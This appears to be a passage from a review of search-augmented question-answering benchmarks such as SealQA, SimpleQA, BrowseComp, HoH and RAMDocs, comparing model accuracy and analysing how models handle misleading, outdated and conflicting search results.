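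The differences are too small to support this. From medium to high effort, o3 got three fewer questions right, and o4-mini and o3-mini each got one fewer, which could easily be chance. The drop nearly disappears on the other 143 SEAL-HARD questions, where o3 got 69 right at medium effort and 67 at high, and o4-mini got 44 at both.

Runs without search are a more direct check, because they have no search results to amplify. On SEAL-HARD without search, o3-mini answered 37 questions correctly at medium effort and 32 at high effort. With FreshPrompt, its score fell from 31 to 29. The drop was larger when the model had no misleading pages to read. These differences are small too, and the team may have updated some gold answers between the runs, but there is no sign here that search results caused the decline.

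Longer reasoning can still lead a model away from a correct answer for other reasons. One published example is the question of which female artist topped Spotify's list of most-streamed artists three years in a row. The gold answer is that none did. At high reasoning effort, o4-mini found that only men had topped the overall list, but then interpreted the question as referring to a ranking of women and switched to Taylor Swift.

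In another example, o3 had to count the wins by American teams at the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest, after 1997. It identified MIT's win in 2022, suspected that this was the only one, and then answered zero. Two authors who read 100 responses from six model setups noted that o3 sometimes overthinks and rejects valid answers. None of these errors depends on a bad web page, and in the Spotify example the wording of the question was enough to cause the mistake.

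Later work suggests that extra computation does help when a model uses it for new searches. In the *Argus* system, a Searcher looks for evidence, and a Navigator records findings and claims in a graph that shows which ones support or contradict each other. When a claim lacks support or the evidence conflicts, the Navigator sends out another search on that point. It then writes the answer from the graph, without rereading the full search history.

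On SEAL-0, the Searcher alone scored 48.9%. Adding the Navigator raised the score to 53.2%, and starting with eight parallel searches raised it to 56.2%. These gains amount to about five and three more correct answers, and each score is an average over three runs. Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of searching and checking, not how long a model thinks about the same results, so they did not test the conjecture itself. But their results do count against the broader idea that more computation does not help on this kind of question.

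The full system scored 7.3 points higher than the Searcher on SEAL-0, a smaller gain than on most of the other tests. The average gain over eight benchmarks was 12.7 points, and the gain on BrowseComp, which asks about facts that are hard to find, was 19.5. More searching may help less when the difficulty is in interpreting the results.

Scores also rise when a model gets several attempts at a question and only one has to be right. Pham and colleagues ran o3-mini and o4-mini five times on each SEAL-0 question at medium effort. At least one attempt was right on 9% of questions for o3-mini and 16.2% for o4-mini, about three times their single-attempt scores.

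If o4-mini had the same 5.4% chance on every question, five independent attempts would solve about 24% of them:

1 − (1 − 0.054)⁵ ≈ 0.24

If o4-mini always solved the same six questions, its score would stay at 5.4%. The actual result lies between the two, so o4-mini could answer about a dozen questions only some of the time. The score overstates the benefit to a user, because the method doesn't identify which of the five answers is correct.

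### Recent and fast-changing facts

Questions whose answers change within a year are the hardest to answer from memory. Search narrowed the gap between these questions and others, but the gap remained large for several models.

| Model | Search | Never changes | Changes over several years | Changes within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | No | 48.1% | 42.3% | 17.2% |
| GPT-5, high effort | Yes | 64.6% | 69.4% | 53.1% |
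| GPT-5 mini, high effort | No | 27.8% | 16.2% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | Yes | 55.7% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| o3, high effort | Yes | 39.2% | 36.9% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 21.5% | 18.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 17.7% | 24.3% | 17.2% |

With search, o3 was less than half as accurate on fast-changing questions as on the others. o3 and GPT-4.1 each answered 11 of the 64 fast-changing questions correctly, although o3 did much better than GPT-4.1 on the rest. GPT-5 answered three times as many of the fast-changing questions correctly as either model.

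GPT-5 mini did better still on fast-changing questions, with 39 correct to GPT-5's 34, possibly because a model that knows more is more likely to answer from memory when it should search, as GPT-5 did with the question about the longest border. However, a difference of five questions is too small to be sure.

Results by the year in which an answer last changed follow the same pattern. With search, o3 at high effort got 45.9% of questions right when the answer dated from before 2024, 15.4% when it dated from 2024 and 14.5% when it dated from 2025. GPT-5 got 67.1%, 61.5% and 58.0%, a gap of nine points between the oldest and newest answers, compared with 31 for o3. Without search, GPT-5 got 50.0% for the oldest answers and 15.9% for those from 2025, so most of its accuracy on recent facts came from search.

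Comparisons with older models by question year are only approximate, because the team seems to have redated some questions between runs. GPT-4.1's percentages are consistent with 56 questions from 2025, while those for o3 and GPT-5 are consistent with 69.

### Question types

Pham and colleagues conclude that models do worst on cross-lingual questions and false premises. This was true of o3, which at high effort with search correctly answered 2 of the 14 cross-lingual questions and 3 of the 11 with false premises. GPT-5 correctly answered 8 and 6 (57.1% and 54.5%), close to its accuracy on the other types, which ranged from 57.1% on temporal tracking to 64.7% on advanced reasoning. With so few questions, the differences between GPT-5's scores mean little.

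o3 did best on temporal tracking questions, getting 45.7% right, compared with about 31% each for advanced reasoning and for telling similar things apart. This is consistent with its poor results on fast-changing facts, because a question can depend on dates without having a recent answer. Finding new information was apparently harder for o3 than putting events in order.

False-premise questions were also the only type on which pasted search results helped DeepSeek-R1. It went from none correct to two on these questions, while its overall score halved. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b went from one to four. Authors who read sample responses also found GPT-4.1 better at noticing false premises with FreshPrompt than without search. Snippets may help here by showing that an event in the question never took place.

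### Conflicting and unhelpful results

With search, nearly every model scored lower on questions whose results were unhelpful (none contained a correct answer) than on questions whose results conflicted. Pham and colleagues conclude that unhelpful results hurt performance more, but the models' scores without search complicate that conclusion.

| Model | Unhelpful: memory | Unhelpful: search | Conflicting: memory | Conflicting: search |
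|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 36.4% | 62.7% | 38.9% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 11.8% | 58.2% | 20.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.5% | 18.2% | 15.3% | 22.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 6.4% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 24.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.9% | 9.1% | 23.6% | 12.5% |

All 17 models that Pham and colleagues tested without search also did worse on the unhelpful group, perhaps because facts that are hard to find on the web are also rare in training data. For some models, search changed scores on the two groups by almost the same amount. GPT-5 gained about 26 points on each, and DeepSeek-R1 lost between 11 and 12 on each.

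The clearest exception is gpt-oss-120b with FreshPrompt, which gained ten points on conflicting questions and only one on unhelpful ones. A model given a single set of snippets can pick out a right answer from wrong ones, but it can't find an answer that the snippets don't contain. GPT-5 could search again, and it answered 69 of the 110 unhelpful questions correctly, compared with 40 from memory.

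## Why accuracy is lower than on simple factual recall

*Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, with web search, answered 96.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly but only 49.5% of SEAL-0 questions. Both benchmarks use short factual questions with one correct answer, and the writers of both looked for questions that models got wrong. Misleading search results are one reason for the gap. Another is that SEAL-0 questions take more work to answer, even after finding the right page.

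### SimpleQA and its verified version

A typical SimpleQA question is "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). Another is which US television station first showed a particular Canadian reality series (KVOS-TV). The facts are obscure, but most are easy to look up. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions.

Wei and colleagues collected questions using a process that excluded disputed facts. One annotator wrote a question and an answer, with a link to a supporting page. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer. The team kept the question only if the two answers matched and the sources came from at least two websites. Answers also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character in a television series had to name the season.

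As a final check on SimpleQA, a third annotator answered 1,000 of its questions. After reviewing the mismatches, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions were flawed, in some cases because reputable sources disagreed. For example, Wikipedia and history.com give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. Such a question is a defect in SimpleQA, whereas SealQA's writers looked for questions that bring up conflicting pages.

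*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cleaned the set further and cut it to 1,000 questions. The original was repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding of Colombian towns. After removing near-duplicates and balancing the topics, the team compared the original sources with answers from search-augmented models and dropped 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, about 12%, mostly because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. That is well above 3%, probably in part because the earlier steps favoured questions that several models had got wrong, which are more likely to have faulty gold answers.

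Without search, the best models of September 2025 answered about half the questions in SimpleQA Verified correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.3% right, o3 51.6% and GPT-5 50.9%. With search, Haas and colleagues report "near perfect performance", so they recommend the test only for measuring memory. The research organization Epoch AI now lists 94% as the best score on the test, about what one would expect from a model that can search.

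### The same models on both tests

Singh and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini as the auto-rater for every score in this table. The last four models are small open-weight agents trained to search.

| Model | SimpleQA, memory | SimpleQA, search | SEAL-0, memory | SEAL-0, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.4% | 96.0% | 14.0% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 84.4% | 7.2% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.8% | 67.7% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
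| Fathom-Search-4B | – | 90.0% | – | 22.5% |
| II-Search-4B | – | 88.2% | – | 17.1% |
| WebSailor-3B | – | 87.1% | – | 9.0% |
| Jan-Nano-128K | – | 83.2% | – | 6.2% |

With search, the small model Qwen3-4B went from answering almost no SimpleQA questions correctly to answering two-thirds of them, but it gained only four points on SEAL-0. Most SimpleQA questions therefore require little more than the ability to look something up. o3's 96.0% on SimpleQA is close to the highest possible score, because roughly 3% of the questions are faulty.

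A high SimpleQA score with search is a poor predictor of how a model will do on SEAL-0. The four small agents score within seven points of each other on SimpleQA, but the best SEAL-0 score among them is more than three times the worst. WebSailor-3B beats GPT-4o on SimpleQA but scores lower than it on SEAL-0.

The gaps are more reliable than the SEAL-0 scores. Pham and colleagues measured at most 17.1% for o3 and 0.0% for GPT-4o, far below the figures in the table. Better search can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-4o scored 7.2% without searching in Singh and colleagues' tests, on questions it had failed every time when Pham and colleagues selected them. A more lenient auto-rater, a different prompt or updated gold answers could all have raised the scores. If Pham and colleagues' figure for o3 is more accurate, the model's gap between SEAL-0 and simple factual recall is about 79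 points instead of 46.

### BrowseComp: hard to find, easy to confirm

SimpleQA is easy for models that can search, but other tests can be hard even without deliberately misleading results. The agent described in *InfoAgent* scores 90.4% on SimpleQA but only 15.3% on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions released in 2025.

A BrowseComp question might describe an unnamed person through five clues. Finding the name may require working through hundreds of candidates. But someone who has the right name only needs to check it against the clues, and a wrong name will usually fail at least one. Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* gives a human baseline of 29.2%, so people find the test hard too.

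The next table compares scores on BrowseComp and SEAL-0. Moonshot AI gave Kimi K2 Thinking the same tools and 300-step limit on both tests. The model's SEAL-0 score is the one on the LLM Stats leaderboard. *Seer* (2026), which presents a method for choosing an agent's next search step, includes scores on all of SEAL-0 and 200 BrowseComp questions for a 397-billion-parameter model without the method. The other two BrowseComp scores appear in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), and the corresponding SEAL-0 scores come from other teams.

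| Model | BrowseComp | SEAL-0 | Same harness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2% | 56.3% | Yes |
| 397-billion-parameter model | 34.5% | 31.5% | Yes |
| GPT-5, high effort | 54.9% | 43.2% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.1% | 53.4% | No |

The gap between BrowseComp and SEAL-0 scores is only three or four points when the harness is the same, but it can be larger. The model card for Qwen3.5-27B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, lists both scores for five models. Four scored 14 to 20 points higher on BrowseComp, and the fifth scored four points higher on SEAL-0. Even so, these gaps are much smaller than those between SimpleQA and SEAL-0.

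BrowseComp and SEAL-0 can be hard for different reasons even when models score similarly on them. On BrowseComp, a model gains a lot from being able to search for longer. DeepSeek-V3.2's score rose from 51.4% to 67.6% when its developers added a way to clear old material as the context window filled up. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports 69.0% for a model that discards its search history in a similar way. On SEAL-0, by contrast, summarizing the history added only about one point to the score of the small model that Pang and colleagues trained.

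### Finding evidence and judging it

A search-augmented model has to find a page that contains the answer and judge whether that page is believable and answers the question exactly as worded. BrowseComp mostly tests finding the page. Its clues make judging easier because the model can use them to reject wrong answers.

On many SEAL-0 questions, a search may not expose a wrong answer. For example, if a model guesses that LeCun, Hinton and Bengio's latest award is the Turing Award and searches to confirm it, it will find many accurate pages that seem to support the guess.

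Search agents often seem to guess first and search afterwards. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) traces where agents got the key information in each query. For every model tested, more than half the queries started from something the model had come up with itself, not from a page it had read. When a search returned a document that supported the correct answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

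Some of the success on BrowseComp comes from memory. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. To reduce the role of memory, *LiveBrowseComp* introduces 335 questions that depend on obscure facts from the previous 90 days. Every model scored below 2% on them without search. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed about the same effort for both.

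### When finding is the main problem

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of BrowseComp's difficulty comes from finding the evidence. It replaces the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so researchers can change the search tool and keep everything else the same.

To build the collection, o3 was given each question with its answer and asked for web pages that supported every clue. Annotators marked the passages that justified each clue, checked whether the documents were enough to answer the whole question, and searched for more if they weren't. The 830 questions that passed have an average of 6.1 evidence documents each, including 2.9 gold documents that state or imply the final answer. For example, if the answer is that a researcher has seven publications, a page that lists all seven is a gold document even if the number never appears on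 it.

To find distractors, the team used GPT-4o to break each question into about seven simpler searches. The Google results provided an average of 76 distractors per question.

A better search tool raised accuracy. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly with BM25, a traditional method that matches words, and 35.4% with a newer method that matches meaning. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1% with the same change. Accuracy stayed close to the share of the evidence documents that the agent retrieved. GPT-4.1 retrieved 16.4% of them with BM25 and 36.9% with the newer method.

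Chen and colleagues then skipped the search and gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question, and it answered 93.5% correctly. Annotators reviewed the questions it missed and confirmed that the documents were sufficient to answer them. Nearly all of GPT-4.1's difficulty with these questions had been finding the evidence among the distractors.

This also helps explain why reasoning effort matters more here than on SEAL-0. With the better search tool, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 13.4% at low effort and 34.6% at high effort, while its average number of searches rose from about two to 24. When evidence is hard to find, a model that keeps searching has a good chance of doing better. On SEAL-0, it may stop searching because it has already found a convincing page.

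Changing the search engine may also matter less on SealQA. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 on SEAL-HARD questions with three commercial search providers (Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl) and finds similar accuracy with all three. But these are all modern web search services, so they may differ less from each other than the two tools for GPT-4.1 do.

### When the right page is not enough

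Pham and colleagues ran a comparable test on SEAL-HARD. They gave four models only the gold documents, so the models did not have to search for evidence or resolve conflicts. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Model | Correct with search | Correct with gold documents only | Still missed, out of 254 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 12.2% (31) | 56.7% (144) | 110 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 update | 15.4% (39) | 49.2% (125) | 129 |
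| GPT-4.1 | 20.5% (52) | 48.0% (122) | 132 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 5.9% (15) | 33.5% (85) | 169 |

Every model did much better when given the gold documents, but none answered more than 57% of the questions correctly. GPT-4.1 missed 202 questions with search and 132 with the gold documents, so about two-thirds of its failures remained after the researchers had removed every misleading page. For o3-mini, about half remained.

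GPT-4.1 scored 93.5% on BrowseComp-Plus but only 48.0% on SEAL-HARD. A model that has the evidence in front of it has largely solved a BrowseComp question, but on SEAL-HARD it often still has to do something difficult with that evidence. To answer the question about American films in the French box office's top 100, for example, it has to go through a hundred titles in a French-language table, decide which are American, and count all 59 correctly.

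The o3-mini result also shows that thinking longer about a page can help when the page is good. With search, the reasoning model o3-mini did worse than the non-reasoning model GPT-4.1, but with gold documents it got 22 more questions right than GPT-4.1. The search comparison is less reliable because the two models used different search methods.

The gold-document scores probably understate what the models could do with complete evidence. LongSeal provides one gold document per question. If Pham and colleagues used the same documents here, the models lacked part of the evidence they needed for some questions. The question about new Google offices, for instance, requires two versions of the same Wikipedia list. Text extraction can also lose information from a web page's charts and tables. Chen and colleagues had people check that their documents were sufficient, but Pham and colleagues don't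 report a similar check.

GPT-4.1 answered 70 more questions correctly with gold documents than with search. The test does not show whether, in each of those cases, the search failed to return the right page or the model saw that page but relied on a different one.

### How people did

People struggled with these questions too. Pham and colleagues asked five graduate-level language-technology researchers, none of whom had helped write the benchmark, to answer 50 SEAL-HARD questions. They could use Google freely for up to 15 minutes per question. On average they got 38.8% right, and the best got 64.0%.

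The participants then received five web pages for each question, one with the correct answer and four that were conflicting or misleading. The average score rose to 50.4% and the best score to 72.0%.

Comparing the two rounds gives a rough idea of how much of the difficulty was in finding the right page. Five people answered 50 questions in each round, giving 250 answers, of which 97 were right with open search and 126 with the curated pages. The curated pages therefore reduced the number of wrong answers from 153 to 124, or by about a fifth. In those 124 cases, people had the right page among the five and still got the question wrong. They may have believed another page, misread the right one or miscounted. Some of the gold answers could also be wrong. The participants had already worked on the same questions, which may have helped them in the second round or made them stick to their first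 answers.

People were less accurate when they took longer to answer. They answered within five minutes in 52.8% of cases and were correct in 53.0% of those. This implies that they were correct only about 23% of the time when they took longer, presumably because harder questions took more time.

The five models that Pham and colleagues compared with these people did worse. On the same 50-question sample, o3 at high effort scored 28.0%, o4-mini 12.0%, o3-mini 8.0%, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o 6.0% each. Newer models have probably passed the human average. GPT-5's 63.8% on all of SEAL-HARD is almost the same as the best person's 64.0% on the sample, but the sample seems to have been harder than the full set, since all five models scored lower on it and GPT-4.1 dropped from 20.5% to 6.0%. Five people from one field are also too few to show what a skilled researcher with more time could do.

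### What the gap cannot show

SimpleQA and SEAL-0 questions differ in several ways besides the reliability of the search results, so the difference between a model's scores on the two benchmarks does not measure the effect of unreliable results alone.

Accuracy is lower on SEAL-0 than on SimpleQA partly because of how the researchers selected the questions. SEAL-0's filter was much stricter and removed the questions that the models could answer with the help of search. Some of the gap would therefore appear even if none of the search results were misleading.

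This selection effect could be large. GPT-5 scored about 37 points higher on the SEAL-HARD questions outside SEAL-0 than on SEAL-0 itself, which is not far short of the 46-point gap between o3's two scores in Singh and colleagues' tests. Some of the 37 points may instead come from SEAL-0 having more questions with seriously misleading search results.

SealQA questions also require reasoning more often than those in SimpleQA Verified. Haas and colleagues used a language model to label the SimpleQA Verified questions and found that 3.7% required reasoning, such as calculating the time between two dates, and 7.3% took more than one step. In SealQA, 72.4% of questions involve advanced reasoning. The two teams used different definitions, but the gap is too large for that to explain it.

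Most of SealQA's answers also change over time, unlike SimpleQA's. A SealQA question can become harder because web pages about it have not been updated, and a correct response can be marked wrong if the benchmark's own answer is out of date.

Unreliable evidence is part of the difficulty, since people and models both did better when researchers gave them the right pages. But to isolate its effect, researchers have to ask a model the same question with different sets of documents.

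## Settling conflicts in a fixed set of documents

Researchers can rule out differences in search by giving every model the same documents and no search tool. They can then add, remove or replace a page and see how the answers change.

### One useful page among many

In LongSeal, the fixed-document version of SEAL-HARD, the model receives one gold document per question, mixed in with 12, 20 or 30 distractors. The score is again accuracy.

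The distractors are real web pages. For each question, Pham and colleagues collected the top ten Google results, the results of three related searches, and ten more pages from before 2023 to add outdated and conflicting information. They then used GPT-4o mini to remove any page that might let a reader work out the correct answer.

The table shows accuracy when the gold document came first, directly after the question.

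| Model | 12 distractors | 20 distractors | 30 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 32.7% | 29.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 24.0% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 10.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o mini fell from 61 correct answers to 16 and then to 10. It answered 23 of the same questions correctly with no documents, so with 20 distractors it did worse than it did from memory, even though the right page came first. GPT-4.1 mini gave only eight fewer correct answers with 30 distractors than with 12.

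Adding distractors also lengthened the average input from 27,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 70,100, so some of the drop may come from the added length rather than from misleading content. Pham and colleagues don't report a comparison with harmless text of the same length.

Earlier models tended to overlook information in the middle of a long input. Pham and colleagues varied the position of the gold document and found no such pattern. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy hardly changed, and Llama-4-Scout did slightly better when the document came later. The four models they tested date from 2024 or early 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

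### The cost of one outdated page

A LongSeal distractor may contain a wrong answer, an outdated answer or no answer, and the score doesn't show which of these causes a model's errors. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) separates outdated passages from irrelevant ones.

Ouyang and colleagues built their questions from changes to Wikipedia. A program compares two monthly copies of an article and finds the sentences that differ. A small language model then discards edits that don't change a fact, such as rewording. If a sentence now names a different chief executive for a company, for example, another model writes a question about who runs the company and records both the current and the outdated answer. The sentence each answer came from serves as its evidence. Repeating this every month produced 96,124 questions, of which they used 10,000 in their tests.

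The model receives the current date, the date each passage was last modified, and an instruction to put the most current information first. A language model grades each answer: 1 point if it is correct, 0 if the model declines to answer, and −1 if it is wrong or misleading. The overall score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong or misleading ones. Unlike SealQA's scoring, this method gives a model more credit for declining to answer than for making a mistake.

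In the next table, the model always has three passages. One contains the current answer, and the other two are either two distractors or a distractor and an outdated passage.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Harmful, no outdated passage | Harmful, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
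| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

Replacing one distractor (a passage without the answer) with a passage that gave an outdated answer lowered these models' accuracy by between 12 and 23 points. Adding four more distractors lowered it by less than three points.

The order of the passages also affected scores, even though their dates were visible. With the same three passages, Llama 3.1 70B scored 79 points when the newest came first and 54 when the oldest came first. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the oldest first, scoring 52 points rather than 7. FreshPrompt, which sorts its snippets from oldest to newest, may therefore help some models and hurt others.

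Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the models could tell which passages were current. Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of the questions correctly when it judged both passages correctly, and 25% when it misjudged both. Even when it recognized the outdated passage, 36% of its answers were harmful if it failed to recognize the current one as current.

Removing old pages before the model reads them is not an easy solution either. Ouyang and colleagues ranked older documents lower in a simulated search engine. The share of searches with an outdated document in the top five results fell from 88% to 50%, but the share with a current document also fell, from 87% to 70%.

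HoH isolates the effect of time better than a test using web search could, because its two passages are versions of the same article. This also makes it less realistic, since outdated pages on the web come from many different sites and usually differ from newer pages in much more than one fact.

### Several right answers and a false one

Every HoH question has a single correct answer, so the model can safely discard any answer that conflicts with it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, a dataset in which the model has to keep some conflicting answers and reject others.

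One question is about the year Michael Jordan was born. A document about the basketball player gives 1963, and one about a professor of the same name gives 1956. Both are right. Another document wrongly gives 1998 for the basketball player, and the model should leave that year out.

RAMDocs has 500 questions like this. Each has one to three correct answers, and one to three documents support each answer. Wang and colleagues also include up to two documents with a false answer and up to two irrelevant or low-quality documents. They make the documents with false answers by replacing the correct name or number in a genuine passage. On average, the model receives 5.5 short documents, of which 3.8 support a correct answer.

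A response counts only if it includes every correct answer and none of the false ones, so a model that gives only 1963 gets no credit.

Wang and colleagues compared four ways of answering. The two simplest are to have the model answer without any documents and to put all the documents into one prompt. The third, an existing method called Astute RAG, has the model write down relevant information from its training, sorts this and the documents into groups that agree, and answers from the most reliable group. The fourth is the team's own method, MADAM-RAG, in which several copies of the same model debate the answer.

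| Model | Memory only | All documents in one prompt | Astute RAG | MADAM-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 31.8% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 20.8% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 13.0% | 28.0% |

Astute RAG roughly halved GPT-4o mini's score, probably because choosing one group of documents discards the other correct answers. (GPT-4o mini seems to have answered only some of the questions, since 2.5% of 500 is not a whole number.)

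### How much a debate helps

In MADAM-RAG, copies of the model act as readers, each answering from one document alone. This stops an answer with only one supporting document from getting lost among the others. Another copy, the aggregator, combines the answers into one and explains its reasoning. The readers see this explanation and can defend or change their answers. The process ends when no answer changes, or after three rounds. In the Michael Jordan example, the readers that answered 1963 and 1956 keep their answers because their documents are about different people, while the reader that answered 1998 can't defend its answer.

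On RAMDocs, the debate scored 1.8 to 5.8 points higher than a single prompt containing all the documents. The smallest gain, for Llama, amounts to nine more correct answers out of 500. The gain was much larger, 16 to 19 points, on part of FaithEval, an older test in which each question has one correct answer and some documents contain altered facts. Debate seems to help more when the model only has to reject false answers than when it must also keep several true ones.

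Most of the benefit on FaithEval came from the aggregator, which raised Llama's accuracy by 19 points, while the extra rounds of debate added 5.3. On RAMDocs, the share of the model's stated answers that were correct rose only slightly over the three rounds, from 67.4% to 68.6%.

The method also takes about 20 model calls instead of one when five or six readers and an aggregator run for three rounds. Wang and colleagues don't compare it with an alternative that uses as many calls or fewer, such as asking the model 20 times and combining the answers, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation.

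Models that debated their answers still lost accuracy when many of the documents were false. Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two correct answers, each answer supported by one document, and added one to three documents that all gave the same false answer. Accuracy dropped by 46% for both the single prompt and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG, which uses debate, also lost accuracy but stayed ahead of both.

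It's unclear whether any method could do well on this task. The false passages are genuine text with one detail changed, so they can be as convincing as the originals, and in the hardest version they outnumber the documents for each correct answer by three to one. A model can reject a false passage if it learned the correct fact in training or if the rest of the passage reveals the change. Otherwise it has little basis for doing so. Nobody has measured how well people do on RAMDocs with only the same documents, so we don't know how far a score of 34% is from the achievable maximum, and the gap may vary by question.

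### Matching the response to the conflict

RAMDocs tests whether a response contains the right answers. Cattan and colleagues' dataset on conflicting search results also tests whether the response handles the conflict properly. Of its 458 queries, 161 have no conflict, 115 have complementary answers, 115 have conflicting opinions or research findings, 62 have outdated information and 5 have misinformation.

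The model receives about nine Google results per query. Each includes the web address, title, snippet, date if there is one, and the most relevant 512 tokens of the page. The model writes a response that cites its sources, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades it in three ways:

- Factual grounding is the share of factual sentences that the search results support.
- Answer recall is the share of responses that include the correct answer, for the 228 queries that have only one.
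- Expected behaviour is the share of responses that suit the type of conflict, such as setting out both sides of a debate.

With an ordinary prompt, the models scored 90.5% to 98.5% on factual grounding and 87.3% to 92.1% on answer recall, but only 59.4% to 68.3% on expected behaviour.

Cattan and colleagues then tested whether naming the type of conflict helps. In one version, the model predicts the type, then uses its prediction to write the response. In another, the researchers give it the correct type. The table shows expected behaviour for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its thinking mode on, the model that did best with the ordinary prompt.

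| Prompt | No conflict | Complementary | Outdated or false information | Conflicting opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.4% | 83.3% | 74.2% | 36.2% |
| Model predicts the type | 74.7% | 83.3% | 75.8% | 73.3% |
| Researchers give the type | 90.1% | 94.7% | 80.3% | 87.9% |

Predicting the conflict type raised this model's overall score from 68.3% to 76.6%, and the whole improvement came from queries with conflicting opinions. With the ordinary prompt, the model's answers to those queries often gave only one viewpoint, or several with a strong bias towards one. On queries with no conflict, the model did slightly worse when it had to predict the type, perhaps because it sometimes predicted a conflict that wasn't there.

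On average across the models, predicting the conflict type added nine points and being given the correct type added 24. The gap reflects how often the predictions were wrong. The best model identified the type correctly for 65.3% of the queries and the worst for 53.1%. Always guessing "no conflict" would have been right for 35%.

Better predictions of the conflict type would probably help users less than the 24-point gain suggests. The grader checks whether the response suits the type of conflict, so telling the model the type nearly tells it what the grader will look for. Telling the model the type helped least with outdated and false information, where the model still had to work out which page was right.

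Small differences between models don't mean much on this test. The grader agreed with human judgments on 89% of a sample of 100 responses, and it is also one of the models in the comparison.

### From wording to sources

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, were among the first to investigate which features of a text lead a model to favour one of two contradictory pages. They collected web pages on contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A model then read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", in both orders, and answered the question each time. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model's answer agreed with it.

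A paragraph's relevance to the question had the largest effect on its win rate. The rate was much higher when Wan and colleagues added a line at the top stating that the text was about the question. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or lowered the win rate, though people tend to find such features convincing.

This result is often summarised as showing that models favour relevance over credibility. But the paragraphs came without a web address, date or page heading, so the models often couldn't tell who had published them. The experiment therefore tested how models respond to text that sounds credible, not to text from a credible source. The models tested, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, are also several generations old.

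Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the source directly. They gave 13 open-weight models two tables about an invented person, place or product that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. The model had to choose between the two values, first with no sources and then with an invented source for each table. Since the facts were fictional and the format was identical, neither memory nor style could decide the matter. The effect of the sources is the change in the probability the model gives to one of the values:

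effect = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources)

Naming the sources did change the models' answers. Models tended to choose government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both types of institution above both types of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

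Schuster and colleagues found that repetition could reverse the models' preference for government sources over social media users. When two tables from different social media users agreed against one from a government agency, all 13 models switched to the social media answer, with an average shift of 34 points. The shift was still 30 points when the second table was just a copy of the first from the same user. When both users were named above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models kept choosing the agency's answer. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of people who supported it.

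This is a weakness on the web, where pages often repeat the same source. It may be partly a product of the method, because Schuster and colleagues measured the probability of each answer before the model had written anything, so the models had no chance to reason about the copy.

### Recognizing a good source and using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, ran a similar test on newer models. In each of their invented scenarios, two sources disagree. One was right in seven of its eight earlier reports and the other in only four. The researchers ask the model which source has the better record and, separately, which claim the evidence supports. They then swap the two records, leave everything else the same, and see how often the model's choice changes with them:

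effect of the record = P(B when B's source has the better record) − P(B when A's source does)

A model that always sides with the better record scores 100 points, and one that ignores the record scores 0. The table's other columns show the size of the change when the researchers varied whether the reports came from separate observations, the timing of the events, or the order of the text.

| Model | Identifies the better record | Effect of the record | Separate observations | Time of events | Order of text |
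|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 99.8 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 87.0 | 1.0 |
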